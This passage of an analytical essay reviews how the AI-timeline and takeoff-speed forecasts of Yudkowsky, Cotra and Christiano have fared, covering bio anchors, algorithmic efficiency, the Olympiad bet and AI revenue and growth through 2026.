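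Yudkowsky's complaint about algorithms was more serious. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given task every two or three years. Yudkowsky reasoned that, if so, someone with only the techniques of 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go program using 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion in 2016. But in 2006 researchers were only just learning to train networks more than a few layers deep, and larger networks didn't help much. Yudkowsky expected future researchers to find different methods too, which would use computation in ways Cotra's report didn't describe.

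In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He read Cotra as estimating the cost of one expensive way to build AI. Once people can afford it, they will probably use it or a cheaper one, so the estimate gives a soft upper limit on the date. A new kind of AI would bring the date forward without refuting the estimate. Cotra, however, had treated the median as a rough central estimate, because she thought other considerations pushed the date later.

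An upper limit of this kind holds only if the expensive route would lead to human-level AI, and Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. The Open Philanthropy character in his essay then points out a contradiction in his position. The report gives an upper limit and is informative if the route works, and if it doesn't, Yudkowsky can't use the report to show that its date is too late.

Yudkowsky's character admits that "there's some justice to that" and separates two claims. The first is that the method reveals very little about the date. The second is that the method's estimate is too late, which he thinks based on his own model. He gives one argument for the second claim, though he calls it merely clever. Gradient descent, which trains a network by many small corrections, had already reduced the computation needed to create a mind by ten orders of magnitude from what evolution used, bringing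 it closer to the computation needed to run a single brain. More knowledge should reduce it further. He declined to name a year.

### How the report has fared

The second claim has done much better than the first. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander used John Crox's comparison of such models' assumptions with figures from Epoch AI. The crucial quantity is *effective compute*, computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

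| Growth | Assumed | Epoch's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency, per year | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute, per year | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Effective compute, over five years | about 600-fold | about 140,000-fold |

After five years the gap is a factor of about 232. The error about algorithms alone accounts for a factor of 65. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but did not account for companies training their models for longer.

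Cotra had acknowledged that algorithms were the part of the model she had thought about least. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra cut this to about 30%, partly because she expected faster progress on narrow benchmarks than towards transformative AI. In fact, efficiency rose much faster on the hard tasks at the frontier than on matching the 2012 program, which was an easy task with few gains left to find.

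The growth rate mattered more than the choice of biological anchor, as a rough calculation shows. Alexander describes the gap to be closed as about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. An anchor wrong by a factor of ten shifts the date by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one at the faster. Cotra's actual model is more complicated, but Alexander likewise finds that dropping all but the most plausible anchor barely changes its result.

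With Epoch's numbers, Crox got a date of 2030. He used Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research. That addition had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and Epoch's numbers moved it another thirteen years.

Yudkowsky was therefore right that the report's date was too late, and he had identified its weakest assumption. But he had said the model should be thrown out, and it turned out to need better numbers. So far it hasn't needed a new paradigm. Alexander finds one notable break in the trends since 2020, around 2024, when models began to use extra computation while working out their answers, but he doesn't think it was the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky meant. He also credits Yudkowsky with allowing for AI to arrive early because deep learning produced results quickly.

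Crox had the benefit of hindsight, and 2030 is still a forecast. Yudkowsky had predicted that people would look back and find that everything had happened on trend, though nobody could have said beforehand which trend. In 2020 Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as forecasters now typically expect. Still, the blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that the figure for algorithms rested on very little research, so people could have foreseen the error.

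### Two technical guesses

Yudkowsky doubted the expensive route because of a guess about GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. He "mostly" suspected that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to the supposed size of a brain and trained with the techniques of the time, would level off not very far beyond GPT-3, behaving "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". GPT-4 didn't exist yet, so he meant roughly one step beyond GPT-3.

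Nobody has run exactly that experiment, because developers changed their training methods as they built larger models. But the guess was badly wrong about where this line of work would lead. Alexander reports that the scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more computation, have mostly held, and that models have moved from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take them hours.

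The other guess concerned mixture-of-experts, a technique that divides a network into smaller parts and combines their work. Yudkowsky said it was "not my mainline prediction" that this would succeed. He added that he wouldn't have drawn attention to it if he had thought it promising, since he didn't want to bring AI closer. But DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models with published designs, both use it. This counts against the guess but supports the argument he was illustrating, that researchers would find more efficient ways to use computation than training one whole network on ever more data. He didn't expect forecasters to be able to account for such methods by changing a growth rate.

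## The 2021 debate with Paul Christiano and how its predictions have fared

By 2021 Yudkowsky's main opponent was Christiano, who defends *gradualism*, the view that AI's impact will accelerate smoothly, with large effects before extreme ones. Christiano had argued for this view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky wrote a hostile commentary on it in September 2021, and the two argued on and off in an online chat until November. MIRI (2021) published the transcripts as the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*.

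### The doubling test

Christiano forecasts that world output will double over a full four years before it first doubles in a single year, and that it will double over eight years before it first doubles over two. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, but *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that it is much faster than any mainstream view implies.

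Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect economic growth to depart from its present trend, so the Lucas critique doesn't refute Christiano. They disagree about whether there will be a period of years when AI is transforming the economy but is not yet far more capable than people.

Christiano expects such a stage because a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and almost as useful, so somebody builds it first. Developers are also trying to make AI useful, so they are unlikely to overlook a simple change that would make it ten times better. If an AI that could take over the world costs a billion dollars to train, an investor seeking profit could probably have made money six months earlier by spending half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over.

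Christiano reasoned the same way about AI that improves AI. If AI gets twice as good every year while people do the research, it should take over the work when it is about as fast as they are, so the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He saw no reason for AI to go from contributing nothing to doubling in seconds, because it would have overtaken the humans well before it was that fast. His gradualism still includes an intelligence explosion, since these shrinking doubling times add up to one year, by the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's chip designers.

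AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, applied a general version of the test to the past, looking for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The only clear case it found was between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, around the spread of farming. The figures for that era are little better than guesses, but farming is one of the transitions Hanson's forecast relies on.

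### Does 95% of the technology have 10% of the impact?

Yudkowsky thought Christiano was wrong to infer an AI's impact from its technology. He replied in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that an AI with 95% of a world-changing AI's technology might not have even 10% of its impact. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% slower. In the Chicago reactor, a tiny change in design made the difference between a reaction that died away and one that kept growing.

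Christiano answered that the Wright Flyer had to get much better before it mattered, and that aviation had become an industry by then. He accepted nuclear weapons as the closest to a real exception, though the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky came to describe the disagreement as "innovation" versus "industry". Yudkowsky was thinking of a new device that suddenly works, and Christiano of a large business that improves a little every year.

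Yudkowsky's larger complaint was that *Takeoff Speeds* treats smooth progress as the default without arguing for it, then explains away each exception. He considered "smooth" just another reference class. Alexander thought both men were playing reference class tennis despite trying not to, with Yudkowsky citing Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and AlphaGo, and Christiano citing chess programs, ships and world output. That seems fair, but Christiano did justify his choice by arguing that money and effort fill the gaps in progress that could otherwise lead to sudden jumps.

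Deciding what to measure is also difficult. In an exchange that Alexander quotes from the comments under the published debate, Matthew Barnett showed that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how well programs predict text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have used that trend to predict when a model would become useful. Yudkowsky agreed, and expected people to find smooth trends behind even the most abrupt takeoff. Christiano offered to forecast revenue, jobs or any benchmark Yudkowsky liked. Yudkowsky's objection shows that a smooth graph can conceal a sudden change in what AI can do, but it gives no reason to expect one at any particular point.

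Yudkowsky also connected the essay with *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thought Christiano was describing a world where investors already know every profitable path to advanced AI and have invested heavily in it. In Yudkowsky's view, somebody often spends heavily on an idea before anyone else notices it. In a later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger of MIRI raised a related objection. He argued that whether some algorithm that needs little compute can reason like a scientist is a fact about the physical world, and that the modest impact of most past inventions doesn't change it.

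### Why output might not show it

Yudkowsky doubted that useful AI would show up in the output figures, even if it came first. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but getting permission to sell it took years, so faster design wouldn't help much. An AI able to build houses would face the same planning laws as human builders. World output is also the sum of a vast number of interdependent activities, so speeding up one barely raises the total. He therefore expected growth to stay roughly on trend until an AI was powerful enough to bypass the obstacles altogether.

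Cotra and Christiano thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries. They agreed that housing and healthcare would be slow to change, but expected explosive growth to begin with chips, data centres, factories, robots and solar panels, where regulators have less influence and the customers are often other companies. Yudkowsky conceded that if AI sped up the whole chip-making cycle, with no human bottleneck, that would be a larger part of a takeoff than he usually imagined.

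This made the doubling test hard to bet on. Christiano thought world output would very likely grow by 10% in some year before the process ended. Yudkowsky said such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would look much more like Christiano's story than his own. But Yudkowsky could win the bet only if the process ended without such growth, and by then it would be too late to collect.

### Chimpanzees and humans

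Yudkowsky's favourite example of a missing middle stage was the human species. He argued that chimpanzees have nearly all the same brain technology as people, yet don't have even a primitive space programme. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology, whereas AI developers select for usefulness. If a small change would have made chimpanzees good engineers, he argued, there was little selection pressure for it.

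Yudkowsky accepted that AI might follow a different path, but thought human evolution still showed what was possible. Evolution can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, yet many abilities arrived together. He inferred that a fairly small change in design must be able to produce them all, and that AI researchers might find a similar change.

They then argued about what that change was. Christiano guessed that it was mainly a bigger brain with more neurons. Yudkowsky pointed to elephants, whose brains are three to four times as heavy as ours. He argued that if size were enough, large animals could have become intelligent long before humans did, so the human line must have had better "algorithms". Cotra objected that elephants have fewer synapses. Christiano added that chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever, and that brains had been growing unusually fast in both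 primates and birds, so whatever makes humans special probably began well before humans existed.

Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had given reasons to believe algorithms improved somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but none for a large improvement between chimpanzees and humans. He replied that his model didn't require one there. This weakens the example considerably, because it looked like a fast takeoff due to the sudden jump at the last step.

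In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), Yudkowsky gave another version of the argument, about an investor who wants faster cheetahs. The investor would copy falcons and ignore humans, because general intelligence produces nothing faster than a cheetah until there is enough of it to build a car. Investors might likewise ignore the path to general AI while specialised systems earned more. Christiano answered that humans are good at breeding animals, so their intelligence would have been useful to the cheetah business long before they could build a car. He argued that early general AI should similarly help the people who build robots before it can replace them.

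### AlphaGo and other jumps

Yudkowsky and Christiano could put numbers on the case of AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's DeepMind. Christiano at first thought the AlphaGo line of programs had come out about five years ahead of the trend. He then redid the estimate using Elo ratings, which are based on game results. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so it had made sixteen years of progress at the earlier rate in five years. After allowing for faster hardware and for rating inflation from self-play, he settled on an estimate of about ten years ahead of the trend.

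Christiano acknowledged that this was a big jump. He attributed it to Go having been a hobby for individual programmers until a large laboratory took it up. He did not expect similar jumps in a field that already had billions of dollars invested in it. Yudkowsky expected neglected areas like Go to keep appearing in AI, and thought one of them could lead to the decisive system.

Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol. Forecasts on the sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus were in fact about 65%, although AlphaGo had by then beaten the European champion.

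AI Impacts researchers looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. For each of 38 measures, they extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of progress a new invention had delivered at once. They found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century's worth. These included nuclear weapons but not AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the boom in deep learning.

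The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so ten events in 38 trends isn't a base rate. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to count without that bias and got a rate of 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who took part in the conversations, argued that the figure for AI should be lower, perhaps 5%. Many of the jumps were also in measures of little practical value. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired a shell six times higher than anything before it and achieved little. The first non-stop transatlantic flight fits Yudkowsky's view better. Aeroplanes had improved gradually, but none had the range to cross the ocean, and the first that did was far faster than any ship.

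In November 2021 Christiano said that a big AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. He expected anything close to transformative AI to come from fields with far more work in them than language models had that year. So far he has been right. The leading systems grew out of language models, and spending on them has become enormous.

### The Olympiad bet

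After weeks of searching, the two found one near-term question they disagreed on, whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put his own probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16% or more. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, chosen by a rule he fixed in advance.

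Other forecasters were no more confident. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters on average gave a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%.

In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Both models missed the problem that counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule.

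Both thought the medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it 16% and Christiano 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two. Someone who had trusted them equally would move to about 67% for Yudkowsky and 33% for Christiano. Even that shift is probably too large, since neither had studied the question for long, and Christiano withdrew it as a recommendation.

Christiano warned beforehand that the bet had little to do with gradualism, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no trend to extrapolate. But he also said that losing would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than the slow scaling-up of models. The way the medal was won supports that update less than he expected. An AI had reached silver standard a year earlier, so a slightly worse version did come first, and the winners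 were language models, by then the most crowded area of the field.

The medal was also a crude measure of ability. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. As Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* explains, the score needed for gold depends on how human contestants do, so AI can win gold easily in a year when the problems suit it.

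Some of Christiano's more casual predictions did worse. He expected competitors to erode the large markup on Nvidia's chips and its shares to lag behind those of other AI companies. Nvidia instead became the most valuable company in the world, which fits poorly with a theory in which competition removes big leads. He also guessed that OpenAI's programming assistant Codex would be worth under $10 million a year at first and then double annually, reaching about $160 million by 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its own assistant, Claude Code, had reached annualized revenue of $1 billion within six months of its release. Yudkowsky earns little credit for this, since he had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would surprise him.

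### Growth and capability up to 2026

Economic growth has not yet shown which view is right. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the effects of the stock-market boom. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected growth to look ordinary until very late. Christiano wrote around 2023 that on both views AI has a large effect on total output only shortly before growth explodes. The effect comes late because an activity that makes up 0.3% of the economy and doubles every year needs roughly five years to reach 10%, and for most of that time its contribution can't be distinguished from normal fluctuations.

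In *paulfchristiano's shortform*, Christiano proposed watching AI revenue to get evidence sooner. He expects revenue to reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes. Someone who expects a fast takeoff must think revenue will stop short of that, and Christiano supposed for the sake of argument that the stopping point was equally likely to fall within each factor of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. Revenue of $1 billion would then rule out a third of that range and favour gradualism by a factor of 1.5, while revenue of $100 billion would favour it by a factor of three. He put revenue at about $1 billion in 2023 and thought it would reach $10 billion within two or three years. By June 2025, OpenAI alone was earning at a rate of $10 billion a year.

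Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who expects a fast takeoff, rejected the calculation. He thinks general AI will need something language models lack, so his view implies nothing about how much language models earn, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also expect that lesser systems won't transform the world first, and that growing revenue makes this harder to believe. He is right about what the position requires, but how much the revenue counts against it depends on the range of revenue he assumed his opponents expected, and few of them would have thought it likely that AI would earn less than $1 billion.

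The growth in AI investment fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. In 2021 Christiano imagined spending on AI rising into the trillions, largely in the hope of future profit, and Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Furman now expects the data-centre boom to be among the largest in US peacetime history.

Capability has risen quickly and without a clear break. Epoch AI reports in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against a previous record of 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this one release added about four months of progress and put the index above its earlier trend. The jump is small compared with AlphaZero's. Gradualists would predict a jump of this size, but it is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because no one can tell in advance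 from a combined benchmark score where a threshold lies.

Christiano nonetheless told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Growth is still ordinary, so a takeover that soon would leave hardly any time for the four-year doubling he forecast in 2018 to happen first. He had never been certain of that forecast, and Alexander reported in 2022 that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. When Yudkowsky asked in 2021 what would happen to the forecast if the decisive events came by 2025, Christiano said that some of its underlying assumptions would have failed and that he wouldn't have much confidence in it.
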